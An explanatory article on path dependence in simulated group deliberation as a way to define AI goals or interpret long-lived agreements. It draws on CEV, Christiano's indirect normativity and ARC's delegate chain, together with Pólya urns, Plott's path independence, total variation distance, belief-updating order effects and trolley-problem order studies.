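# Path dependence in simulated group deliberation

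## What a simulated group deliberation is and what it is meant to settle

A simulated group deliberation is a computed or hypothetical process in which models of several people reason together until they reach a conclusion, or verdict. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have proposed using such verdicts to define goals for AI systems that nobody can yet write down. A verdict could also settle the meaning of a term that the parties to a long-lived agreement left open. A verdict is path dependent if the same people, working from the same material, would have reached a different verdict by another route.

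The wider strategy is indirect normativity: specifying a goal by pointing to a process that would determine it, instead of stating the goal directly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, credited the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, a short encyclopaedia entry, gives as its example whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, and some philosophers have long defined a person's good in much the same way. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has a compact version. Let w be a possible world and U(w) a number that measures how good w is. Then

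U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after idealized reflection,

and a powerful AI system should take the action for which the expected value of U(w) is highest. Nobody has to know U in advance. The definition is only as clear, though, as the account of "idealized reflection" that goes with it.

### Why anyone would define a goal this way

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued against the obvious alternative, writing a list of moral principles into the machine, which he thought would fail even if the programmer transferred every item correctly. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a system that pursued ten of them would override the rest. It might, for example, keep people from harm by restricting their liberty. A list also fixes in place the morality of the year it was written. Yudkowsky recalled that black Americans had to ride in the back of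 the bus within living memory, and he wondered which normal practice of his own day would horrify people later. He also thought that programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else.

Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which takes its main title from Yudkowsky's essay, contrasted programming in a specific normative theory with building a system to discover what goals people would want on reflection. The personal blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects that the second approach only postpones the trouble, because philosophers disagree about the method of ethics as well as its conclusions, and a designer who specifies a method has still taken a side. The objection seems right, but it does not remove the advantage Yudkowsky cared about most, which is that a process, unlike a fixed list, can correct a mistake its designer did not notice.

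### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his volition, because Fred would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was.

Harder questions need more than one fact. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone wants to know his volition on what code a benevolent AI should run. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he cannot yet formulate. Yudkowsky granted that versions of Fred from different possible histories would probably write different AIs. So path dependence is a concern even for one person deliberating alone.

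Yudkowsky called the rule that leads from a person's present mind to their volition a "dynamic", and he proposed three rough measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now.

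Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies such a dynamic to all of humankind. It extrapolates what people would wish if they "knew more", as in the diamond example, "thought faster", and were "more the people we wished we were". Thinking faster would let them find a simple way to get something they now pursue clumsily, as they would after another week's thought. The third condition covers cases like Fred's, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The extrapolation leaves out the killing.

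The deliberation involves a group because of the condition that people "had grown up farther together". People influence one another in real life, and Yudkowsky hoped that some of those influences make them kinder, so the dynamic has to estimate how they would interact. He did not want to extrapolate who someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell. The dynamic may discard influences that people would judge not worth extrapolating; his example is trashy television.

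CEV then combines people's wishes, but not by majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity can counter a slight, muddled preference held by 60%. Blocking an outcome takes less agreement than steering the world towards a specific one. Where people's later choices remain unpredictable, the system should keep their options open. If spread and muddle grow too great, it should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down.

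Yudkowsky did not regard these rules as final, and within days he called the essay obsolete. He had treated choosing a first process for finding out what humanity wants and describing a pleasant world to live in as one task. On reflection, he placed the rules about weighing wishes mostly with the description of a pleasant world. Because the first process could rewrite or replace itself, programmers would not need to get it exactly right, but they would still choose where it starts. Yudkowsky left open whether different acceptable starting definitions would settle into different stable end points or all arrive at essentially the same one. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the proposal's main problems the possibility that human values do not converge.

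### Christiano's modelled person

CEV states what the extrapolated wishes should be like without describing in detail a process that would produce them. Christiano's 2012 proposal describes a process and accepts whatever comes out of it. The steps are these:

1. Choose one human being and build a mathematical model of that person's brain, so that the model fixes how the person would respond to any experience.
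2. Specify, again mathematically, a virtual environment that puts enormous computing resources at the person's disposal.
3. Consider what would happen if the modelled person spent a very long time there, perhaps centuries by their own clock, working out what is good.
4. Take the person's eventual output, a function U that assigns each description of a world a number between 0 and 1.
5. Give U to the real AI system as its goal.

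Nobody needs to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is exactly defined but which no one can compute by counting. The AI system would likewise have to reason about U without evaluating it. For example, it might infer that a decent person who had thought for centuries would be unlikely to favour a world in which everyone is dead, and it could act on that inference.

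Christiano thought the scheme was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI system could pursue it without added restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The scheme is useful here because it specifies every step, so a critic can ask what would happen if a particular step were different.

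The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later restated the idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to get an AI system to give honest answers about what it knows. The 2012 version was awkward because it required the AI system to reason about an immensely long abstract computation and relied on a hypothetical person in circumstances very unlike any real person's. ARC's version instead relies on people in the futures that the AI system already considers when it plans.

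A person today cannot evaluate the distant future, since deciding, for instance, whether an alien form of life has moral value may take concepts that humans do not yet have. But they can judge the next 24 hours. From the predicted versions of themselves tomorrow, they pick the one they would most like to hand the decision to, preferring, say, a version who has eaten to one who missed a meal. This delegate is called H1. The AI system then predicts whom H1 would pick, which gives H2. After a great many rounds, the chain reaches Hlimit, a delegate who has learned enough to have opinions about the far future. The AI system chooses its action now by predicting how much Hlimit would like it.

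The chain depends on some large assumptions, including that an AI system can fairly easily keep people safe while it gathers resources for them, and that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide. Since the real world is uncertain, each link would also have to be a probability distribution over delegates. ARC says it is difficult to work out how to combine the delegates' judgements, but believes the problem can be solved. Small errors at each link could also lead the whole chain off course. ARC accepts that risk because people already face it in ordinary life, where their daily choices affect who they will be tomorrow.

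One of ARC's examples concerns the route by which a person reaches a conclusion. A brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years after seeing it a person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years seems wrong to them. ARC's tentative remedy is to compare this person with the many versions of them who saw other advertisements that seemed equally harmless beforehand. Almost all of those versions think the paperclip outcome is bad, so the AI system should discount the exception. ARC also describes a case where this remedy fails. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly derange a human being, the average over all of them favours the deranged conclusion. ARC would therefore override the average in favour of the condition that most resembles those to which humans are adapted. This is sensible, but somebody, or some system, has to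 judge which conditions suit human reasoning before the conclusions can count.

A commenter in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worried that people have wants they would disown if they could see into their own minds, and that some want to hurt others to get ahead. The condition in CEV that spares Steve is aimed at such wants. ARC's version gives weaker protection because it depends on people choosing delegates who have outgrown such wants.

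### From one person to a group of signatories

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to installing a "philosopher-sovereign" and expects any choice of whose brain to model to be extremely controversial. It suggests modelling many people, possibly everyone, and looking for a consensus among them, which would make Christiano's explicit process similar to Yudkowsky's group-based one.

The same device could also settle what the terms of an agreement mean. Parties who sign an agreement meant to last for centuries cannot foresee every case to which their successors will have to apply it. They might add a clause under which a disputed term means whatever models of the signatories would conclude it means after long deliberation together. Here, a signatory is a real party to the agreement, and a participant is a modelled person inside the simulation. The clause is appealing because it leaves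 the decision to better-informed counterparts of the signatories rather than to an outsider.

Suppose that three signatories, A, B and C, once reserved resources for "flourishing lives" and must now choose among three interpretations of the phrase. Option x covers only biological humans, option y covers any mind with felt experience, and option z covers any agent with preferences.

| Signatory | Ranking, best first | Reason |
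|---|---|---|
| A | x, y, z | The signatories had human beings in mind when they signed. If the phrase must stretch, it should stretch to beings that can feel how their lives go, and software that merely has preferences may feel nothing. |
| B | y, z, x | Felt experience is what makes a life go well or badly for the one who lives it. Failing y, it is better to include some agents that feel nothing than to shut out every non-human mind that does feel. |
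| C | z, x, y | To flourish is to get what one wants, whatever one is made of. Failing z, C wants a boundary that anyone can check, and nobody can test reliably for felt experience. |

Each option comes first once, second once and last once, so together the rankings favor no option. Deliberation might change the rankings. For instance, C ranks y low partly because of a belief about what science can measure, so a convincing test for felt experience could move y up.

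### What the clause leaves open

"Whatever our models would conclude" is not yet a specification. Someone has to fix at least six things:

- the participants, including how many copies of each signatory take part and how much of the person the model contains. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, as *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* observes, which is a reason to leave it out; but the capacity to suffer also grounds empathy, which is a reason to keep it.
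- the starting information, such as records of the original negotiation or the current science of consciousness.
- the environment, from computing power and bodily comfort to whether the participants know that they are models.
- the rules of interaction: who may talk to whom, on which questions, in what order, and whether anyone may confer in private.
- the voting rule, which turns several views into one verdict if disagreement remains. CEV's weighting by strength and clarity is one candidate, and a plain majority is another.
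- the stopping rule, which might be a set number of years, or a long stretch in which nobody changes their mind.

The designer is whoever settles these matters. The procedure is everything the designer fixes apart from the participants' starting values. It includes the agenda and the framing of the options, and it may affect the verdict.

The stopping rule shows how odd some of these choices are. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's scheme replaces the question of right and wrong, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run a simulation, about which hardly anyone has intuitions. The post allows that a modelled person's views might stabilize, in which case the exact length would matter little. It also considers the possibility that one answer is so clearly better than the rest that people who had settled on a lesser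 one would recognize it and move to it. If there is such an answer, A, B and C should reach it under almost any sensible procedure. If there isn't, they may stay with whichever answer they happen to reach first, and the signatories will have bound themselves to a verdict that depends partly on the setup as well as on A, B and C. If A, B and C are held fixed, how much of the verdict comes from the other parts?

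## What path dependence means and how to measure it

Measuring path dependence requires a testable definition. Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that scholars had stretched the term until it meant little more than that history matters. He proposed stricter definitions and illustrated them with urns of coloured balls.

In his notation, a process produces an outcome x at each step, and the history h_t lists what has happened up to step t. A function G_t turns the history into the next outcome, or into probabilities for it:

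x_{t+1} = G_t(h_t)

Page calls a process path dependent if the order of past events can affect the next outcome. If the outcome depends on which events occurred but not on their order, he calls the process "phat" dependent ("phat" is an anagram of "path"). One of his examples is a jury whose members announce their opinions in turn. If each juror considers only how many earlier jurors said guilty and how many said innocent, the process is phat dependent. If jurors also consider who spoke before whom, it is path dependent.

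### When history stops mattering

A past event can affect the next few outcomes of a process without changing how often each outcome occurs in the long run. Page calls a process outcome dependent if its next outcome depends on the past, and equilibrium dependent if its long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past.

Suppose that A, B and C adopt a working answer, x or y, and review it once a year. When they hold x, they switch to y with probability 0.3. When they hold y, they switch to x with probability 0.2. If the designer starts them on x, they hold x a year later with probability 0.7. If the designer starts them on y, they hold x a year later with probability 0.2. The difference between these two probabilities is 0.5 after one year, and it halves every year, so after ten years it is about 0.001. In the long run, they hold x in about 40% of years, whichever answer they started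 with.

By the Ergodic Theorem, a process has a single long-run distribution, whatever happened at the start, if it has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), an undergraduate textbook, proves that the distribution is unique. Page thinks that people who study history neglect this theorem. Anyone who claims that a very long deliberation depends on its route has to say which condition fails.

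The conditions fail easily, though, for example when the stopping rule makes an answer final once it survives three reviews in a row. A group that starts on x then ends with x about 50% of the time, while a group that starts on y ends with x only about 25% of the time. The gap is permanent because deliberation stops once an answer is final.

If the group deliberated for a fixed term of a thousand years, its starting point would no longer affect the verdict, but the verdict would still be whichever answer the group happened to hold at the end. If the group can hold a vast number of positions, even a thousand years may be too short to remove the effect of the starting point. Page warns that a process can take so long to reach equilibrium that the equilibrium is a meaningless prediction.

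### The Pólya urn

The textbook example of path dependence is the Pólya urn. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour and repeats this indefinitely. In a crude model of deliberation, each red draw is a speech for x and each blue draw is a speech for y, so every speech makes another on the same side more likely.

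The probability of drawing red, red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. The probability of drawing blue, red, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Three reds and a blue can come in four orders, each with this probability, so the chance of exactly three reds in four draws is 4/20, or 1/5. The chances of zero, one, two and four reds are also 1/5 each. For any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely. In a single run, the share of red balls eventually settles down, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

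The first draw has a lasting effect. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue. Wallstrom (2011) proved in *The equalization probability of the Pólya urn* that if an urn has b black balls and w white ones, where b is larger, the chance of the numbers ever becoming equal is twice the chance of getting at most w − 1 heads in b + w − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Here b = 2 and w = 1, so the chance of a tie is twice the chance of no heads in two tosses, or 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Without a tie, red stays ahead forever. After a tie, either colour is equally likely to end up as the majority. Blue therefore ends up as the majority with probability 1/4, and red, the first colour drawn, with probability 3/4.

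In Page's terms, the urn is phat dependent rather than path dependent, because the next draw depends only on how many balls of each colour are in the urn, not on the order of past draws. Three reds and a blue, for example, leave four red balls and two blue ones whichever order they came in. The urn is also equilibrium dependent in his terms. *Path Dependence – A Foundational Concept for Historical Social Science* has a broader definition, on which a random process is path dependent if it is non-ergodic, meaning roughly that its long-run behaviour can differ from one run to the next. According to *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026), the urn's draws are exchangeable (reordering them does not change their probability) and yet non-ergodic. The urn is therefore path dependent on the broader definition.

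Because of this distinction, a test that only reorders speeches can miss path dependence. Suppose a designer records the speeches from one run, plays them to a fresh copy of the group in a different order, and then lets the group carry on. If the group behaves like a Pólya urn, the reordering has no effect, and the designer may conclude that the path doesn't matter. But the choice of first speaker would still have mattered, because it affects which speeches follow.

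Page built another urn, the Burden of History process, in which the order of the draws matters. Each draw keeps adding balls of its colour in later rounds, so the first draw accounts for about half the balls in the long run, the second for about a quarter, and so on. Red's long-run share lies between 1/2 and 3/4 if the first two draws are red then blue, but between 1/4 and 1/2 if they are blue then red. The first colour drawn ends up ahead with probability 1, compared with 3/4 in Pólya's urn.

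It is easy to misread that 3/4. As *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) explains, given the share L at which one colour eventually settles, the draws behave like independent draws that produce that colour with probability L. It follows that every draw, and not just the first, has a 3/4 chance of matching the eventual majority. But the thousandth draw tends to match because the urn is usually lopsided by then. To find out what a draw contributes, someone has to interfere with it. Forcing the first draw to be red instead of blue raises the chance of a red majority from 1/4 to 3/4. Forcing the thousandth draw to be red instead of blue raises it by about 0.001. (For the nth draw, the change is (1 − 2^−n)/n.)

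A growing early lead also does not prove that the outcome depended on the path. Electric cars once outsold petrol cars, and both technologies improved as they spread. Petrol gained more from spreading, partly because people could carry it to a farm in a can, and Page suspects that it would win almost every rerun of history. Likewise, an argument may gather support early in a deliberation because it is good, and it would have won whenever it was raised. In some groups, people who have heard many speeches for x may instead feel that y deserves a hearing. Similarly, in Page's Balancing Process, each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour, and the urn always settles at half red and half blue.

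### Choosing in batches

The economist Charles Plott approached the subject without any randomness. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied rules that take a menu of options and return the ones to choose. Write f(A) for what a rule returns from menu A. The rule is path independent if, for any two menus A and B,

f(A ∪ B) = f(f(A) ∪ f(B)).

Path independence means that if a group splits the options into batches, chooses from each batch and then chooses among the winners, it will end with what it would have chosen from all the options together.

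Plausible rules can fail this condition. Suppose the signatories agree to choose the middle interpretation of "flourishing lives", or the broader one if only two remain. Option x is the narrowest and z the broadest, so the group chooses y when it considers all three together. But if it first compares x and y, it keeps y, then compares y with z and chooses z.

*Stable and metastable contract networks* (2022) breaks path independence into two simpler properties. Heredity requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Independence from rejected alternatives requires that removing options that lost does not change the choice. The middle rule violates both, since it chooses y from all three options but chooses z when x is removed.

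The same paper cites a theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski that suggests path independence has a considerable drawback. Any rule that satisfies the condition and always returns at least one option is equivalent to drawing up one or more rankings and keeping every option that tops at least one of them. With the rankings of A, B and C, such a rule keeps x, y and z. The result is the same however the options are batched, but the signatories still have no decision. Majority votes between pairs of options would force one, but they can violate Plott's condition because majority preferences can form a cycle, in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

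Plott's condition also leaves out persuasion. It applies to a fixed rule, but deliberation can change the rankings that go into that rule. A group's verdict could therefore be path-dependent even if it votes by a path-independent rule.

Page has a related result about a decision maker who considers proposals one at a time and can return to a rejected proposal but cannot undo an approval. Suppose that three proposals each cost 5, and that each pair of approved proposals brings a benefit of 6. The decision maker rejects the first two, then approves all three on seeing the third, for a gain of 18 − 15 = 3. The order of the proposals makes no difference. Page shows that a decision maker can always do this well if the proposals only help one another, so order can worsen the result only if some of them conflict. For example, if A, B and C commit their whole reserve to a settlement for humans, they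 cannot spend it on a better project proposed ten years later.

Page remarks that history would rarely matter in this model without some irreversibility, because people could undo what they had done. Simulated deliberation should therefore be less prone to path dependence, since its participants commit no real resources while they talk, unless the rules forbid them to reopen settled questions.

A group's habits may be harder to undo than its decisions. In *When Order Affects Performance*, Bednar and Page (2018) modelled how behaviour learned under one institution spills over into others. A group that learned to bargain over its first question might keep bargaining when a second question called for evidence.

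### Other reasons why verdicts differ

Suppose that ten participants are divided between x and y. At each step, one of them changes sides, with equal chances of a move from x to y or from y to x, until all ten agree. A theorem in *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* implies that the chance of ending with y equals the share of participants who started with y. The chance is 70% if seven of the ten start with y and 50% if five do.

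This is sensitivity to starting values, and it is mostly welcome, because a verdict that didn't depend on the signatories' views would hardly be theirs. In the example, outcomes also vary randomly between runs. When five participants start with y, half of all runs end with y and half with x, even though the people and the procedure are the same.

Path dependence can arise without anyone intending it. An alphabetical speaking order can tilt a verdict as much as one chosen to manipulate the group. A designer could also manipulate the group without relying on path dependence, by forging the records of the original negotiation, which might mislead participants whatever order they read them in. But a path-dependent procedure does give a manipulator more ways to influence the outcome.

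Some effects of order are harmless. Participants should probably learn some statistics and neuroscience before they weigh evidence about felt experience. If they see the evidence before they can follow it, their early opinions may differ from those of a group that learned the background first. The difference should disappear once they have caught up and reviewed the evidence. If the two groups still disagree when both understand all the material, missing background no longer explains the disagreement.

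### Measuring the effect of a procedure

In principle, as Page describes, we can test whether history matters by running a process many times, sorting the outcomes and comparing the distributions. Historians can't rerun the twentieth century, but if resources allow, the designer of a simulated deliberation can rerun the deliberation with the same participants and change only one part of the procedure.

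Let P(v) be the share of runs that reach verdict v under one procedure, and Q(v) the share under the other. One reasonable measure of procedure sensitivity is the total variation distance,

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

where the sum covers every possible verdict. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no verdict in common. Suppose that a group reaches y in 70% of runs when it hears the case for y first, and in 50% of runs when it hears the case for x first. It reaches x in all other runs. Then

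d = ½ (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2.

If each run under one order were paired with a run under the other so that as many verdicts as possible matched, 20% of the pairs would still have different verdicts.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much verdicts vary when the setup stays the same. If order had no effect and the group reached y in half of all runs, the distance between two batches of ten runs would still average about 0.18 by chance. A designer who saw y seven times out of ten under one order and five times out of ten under the other would therefore have little evidence that order matters. With a hundred runs in each batch, the average distance due to chance falls to about 0.06, and a distance of 0.2 starts to suggest a real effect. A simple check is to run two batches under the same order and see whether the distance between orders is clearly larger than the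 distance between those batches.

A real effect of order may still be small compared with the random variation between runs under the same order. In the example, two runs that both hear the case for y first disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Two runs under different orders disagree with probability 0.5, which is not much more. If a group reached x and y equally often under every order, the distance would be 0, but its verdict would still be a coin toss. A signatory would want to know both the distance and how often runs under the same order disagree before accepting the result.

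Whether an influence on the verdict counts as luck depends on who controls it. In a deliberation that works like Pólya's urn, the effect of who speaks first is part of the variation between runs if a lottery picks the speaker, but part of the procedure if the designer does. In the second case, if the verdict is the eventual majority, the distance between the verdict distributions under the designer's two options is 0.5.

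The measure can also understate path dependence because it covers only the comparisons the designer makes. Six arguments can come in 720 orders, and a designer who tries two of them may miss the pair whose outcomes differ most. Total variation distance also gives a switch from x to y the same weight as a switch from x to z, even if the signatories would barely mind one and would be appalled by the other.

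### Deterministic simulations

A designer might try to avoid path dependence by making the simulation deterministic. This usually means fixing the seed, the starting number from which a program calculates its "random" numbers. With the same seed, a program will normally repeat the same run exactly, so the group reaches the same verdict every time. Christiano's modelled person would likewise produce exactly one function U, because his definition is mathematical.

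But suppose, as in the example, that 70% of seeds lead to y under one order and 50% under the other, so the distance is 0.2. With a single seed, every run under a given order leads to the same verdict, x or y. The measured distance is then 0 if the two orders give the same verdict and 1 if they don't. Other seeds would still lead to the same verdicts as before, so the designer's arbitrary choice of seed now helps to settle what "flourishing lives" means. A signatory could fairly ask why the designer chose that number.

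Removing random numbers from the simulation would not help if trivial details can have large effects. Page uses the term "sensitivity to initial conditions" for deterministic systems in which repeated steps magnify a tiny difference at the start. In such a simulation, renaming a participant or moving a chair might change the verdict, and identical reruns would never reveal this. The designer has to reintroduce variation, by using many seeds or many trivially different setups, and then look at the spread of verdicts. Averaging those verdicts into one would be a separate choice. Nobody can run this test on a simulation as large as Christiano's, so any estimate of its sensitivity has to come from theory and from deliberations small enough to run.

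## Why the order of arguments can change a single reasoner's conclusion

Who speaks first in a group can matter simply because people react to one another. The order of arguments can also affect someone who deliberates alone, as Christiano's modelled person does. Whether it does depends on how the person takes in each new consideration, and one well-known kind of ideal reasoner would be unaffected.

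### The Bayesian benchmark

That reasoner learns by Bayesian conditioning. They start with a probability for a hypothesis H and, on learning some evidence E, replace it with P(H | E), the probability of H given E. After two pieces of evidence, the result is

P(H | E₁ and E₂) = P(H) × P(E₁ and E₂ | H) / P(E₁ and E₂).

Nothing on the right-hand side changes if E₁ and E₂ trade places.

Suppose C thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of software feels anything, or odds of 1 to 4. C then learns of a test result that is six times as likely if the software feels something as if it doesn't. This multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4. A second finding is half as likely if the software feels something, so it halves the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If C learns of the second finding first, the odds fall to 1 to 8 and then rise to 6 to 8, which is 3 to 4 again.

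C is guaranteed to reach the same conclusion in both orders only if C learns the same things in both. If a designer always puts the strongest argument first, an argument's position is a clue to its strength, so changing the order changes the evidence. C must also be certain of each piece of evidence after learning it, and remember anything that bears on later pieces. Finally, C must have decided beforehand how likely each piece of evidence would be if H were true.

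The guarantee that order doesn't matter applies to an ideal Bayesian, who has little need to deliberate. Such a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from their beliefs, so an argument that brings no new facts can't change their conclusion. The person in Christiano's model would spend centuries on arguments of that sort, so the guarantee fits their deliberation badly.

### Evidence that falls short of certainty

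The philosopher Richard Jeffrey relaxed the condition that evidence be certain. Suppose C listens to a muffled recording of the original negotiation, in which the chief negotiator said either "minds" or "men". Let E be the claim that the word was "minds". If listening leaves C with probability q for E, Jeffrey's rule sets the probability of any other hypothesis H at

P_new(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E).

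Order can matter here because C ends at whichever number comes last. C starts at 50% for E, and a first recording takes C to 80%. A second recording, on which the word sounds more like "men", takes C down to 40%. If we apply the rule to the same two numbers in the opposite order, C goes to 40% and then to 80%.

Marc Lange argued in 2000 that this is not a defect. His reasoning, as *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell 2019) explains it, is that reversing the numbers does not reverse the experiences behind them. The example supports this. In the first order, the second recording cuts the odds on "minds" from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 3, dividing them by six. In the reversed order, it cuts them only from even to 2 to 3, which is a much weaker effect. If C first heard a recording that really divided the odds by six, C would go from 50% to about 14%. The other recording, which multiplies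 the odds by four, would then raise C to 40%, where the first order ended.

Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that the input to the rule should be this multiplier, known as a Bayes factor, rather than the new probability. Multipliers give the same product in any order. But *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, a philosophy blog post, points to an objection that Daniel Garber raised in 1980. If C plays the first recording three times and multiplies the odds by four each time, C ends up about 98% sure of "minds" despite learning nothing after the first playing. Arguments are repeated in any long deliberation, so a participant who followed Field's rule mechanically could become nearly certain through repetition alone.

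A second difficulty is that the effect of a recording depends on C's other beliefs, such as whether somebody tampered with the tape. A theorem that Carl Wagner published in 2002 implies, roughly, that two experiences produce the same final beliefs in either order only if each has the same multiplier whether it comes first or second. Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that no rule for turning experiences into inputs can meet this condition and also account for the influence of background beliefs. Lange still seems right that reversing Jeffrey's numbers is a poor test of whether order matters, but this doesn't show that two real experiences would have the same combined effect in either order.

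### Memory and interpretation

People also fall short of the benchmark in simpler ways, such as forgetting earlier arguments. Suppose C starts at 50% and hears three arguments for including software in the agreement, each of which should double the odds, and three against, each of which should halve them. With a perfect memory, C ends at 50%. But if C weighs only the last four arguments, and the three against came last, C ends at 20%. In the opposite order, C ends at 80%. A designer could prevent this by giving participants perfect recall.

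Perfect recall helps less when one argument changes how C interprets the next. Suppose the signatories' papers include a letter that could support either x, the interpretation limited to humans, or y, which covers any mind with felt experience. C reads the letter as support for whichever side it already favours, and doubles the odds on that side. Each side also has one clear argument, which triples the odds in its favour. If C starts undecided and meets the argument for x, then the letter, then the argument for y, the odds on x go from 1 to 3, then 6, then 2, so C ends 67% confident in x. If the two clear arguments are swapped, C ends at 33%. If the letter came last, the clear arguments would already have cancelled out, and C would have no leaning to affect how it read the letter.

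Rereading the letter at the end may not fix this, because by then C leans towards one side as a result of the first reading and will probably read the letter the same way again. Rereading helps only if C can set aside the conclusion from the first reading, which is much harder than remembering the letter.

### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, a general account of order effects. In this model, people use their current belief as an anchor and adjust it as each item arrives. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe a contrast effect central to the model, in which a negative item lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and a positive item raises it less.

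Write S for the current belief, between 0 and 1, and s for the strength of the new item. In a simple version,

- after a positive item, S becomes S + s(1 − S);
- after a negative item, S becomes S − sS.

Each item moves the belief in proportion to the distance left in that direction, which is the distance to 1 for a positive item and to 0 for a negative one. For example, a reasoner might start at 0.5 and receive one positive and one negative item, each of strength 0.5. If the positive item comes first, the belief rises to 0.75, and the negative item then halves it to 0.375. If the negative item comes first, the belief drops to 0.25, and the positive item then closes half the distance to 1, raising it to 0.625. The last item has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. They call the opposite pattern, in which early items have more influence, a primacy effect.

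With a positive item of strength p and a negative one of strength n, the two orders produce final beliefs that differ by p × n, whatever the starting belief. If all the items point the same way, order makes no difference. For example, two positive items of strengths 0.5 and 0.2 leave 50% and 80% of the remaining room respectively, whichever comes first.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected this recency when people report a belief after every item and the evidence is mixed. When people report only at the end of a short series of simple items, their model predicts primacy, because people anchor on the first item and treat the rest as a single adjustment. If the items are complex, people tend to process them one by one anyway, so the model again predicts recency. Long series tend to produce primacy because each new item changes people's beliefs less.

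Experiments support part of this. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the p × n formula suggests. The effect persisted after training designed partly to help people understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors, who must revise their beliefs as documents come in. But the step-by-step formula may not describe everyone. In experiments by the economist Sarnoff, people who received signals one at a time seemed to process them in aggregate, so their latest belief and the newest signal could not fully explain their next belief.

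The model is therefore a poor basis for correcting a verdict. To subtract the order effect, a designer would first have to know whether participants updated after each argument or only at the end, because the two methods bias the verdict in opposite directions.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

These experiments concern judgments of fact or value that often have a right answer. Participants who have to interpret "flourishing lives" face moral questions, and people trained to think about such questions might be less swayed by order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by showing moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups.

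Two of the dilemmas come from the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar. Most people think pushing the man is worse, but those who see Push first tend to judge diverting the boxcar just as harshly, while those who see Switch first tend to accept diverting it and still condemn pushing. All three groups showed order effects of similar size.

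The researchers then asked whether people endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Schwitzgebel reported in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), that 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, worked in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Everyone had seen every case by then, so the groups differed only in the order in which they had seen them. Schwitzgebel suspected that many philosophers had picked a principle to justify judgments that the order had already shaped.

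The follow-up was larger and tested expertise under more favorable conditions. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects rated acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Everyone saw Switch and either Push or Drop, a variant in which someone pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor.

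| Case | Average badness if first | Average badness if second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Ratings of each case moved towards those of the case before it, and ratings of Switch moved most. As a result, 45% of people rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, but only 24% did when Switch came first. The total variation distance for that comparison is 0.21, so at least about a fifth of respondents would have answered it differently in the other order, and the rest may have been unaffected.

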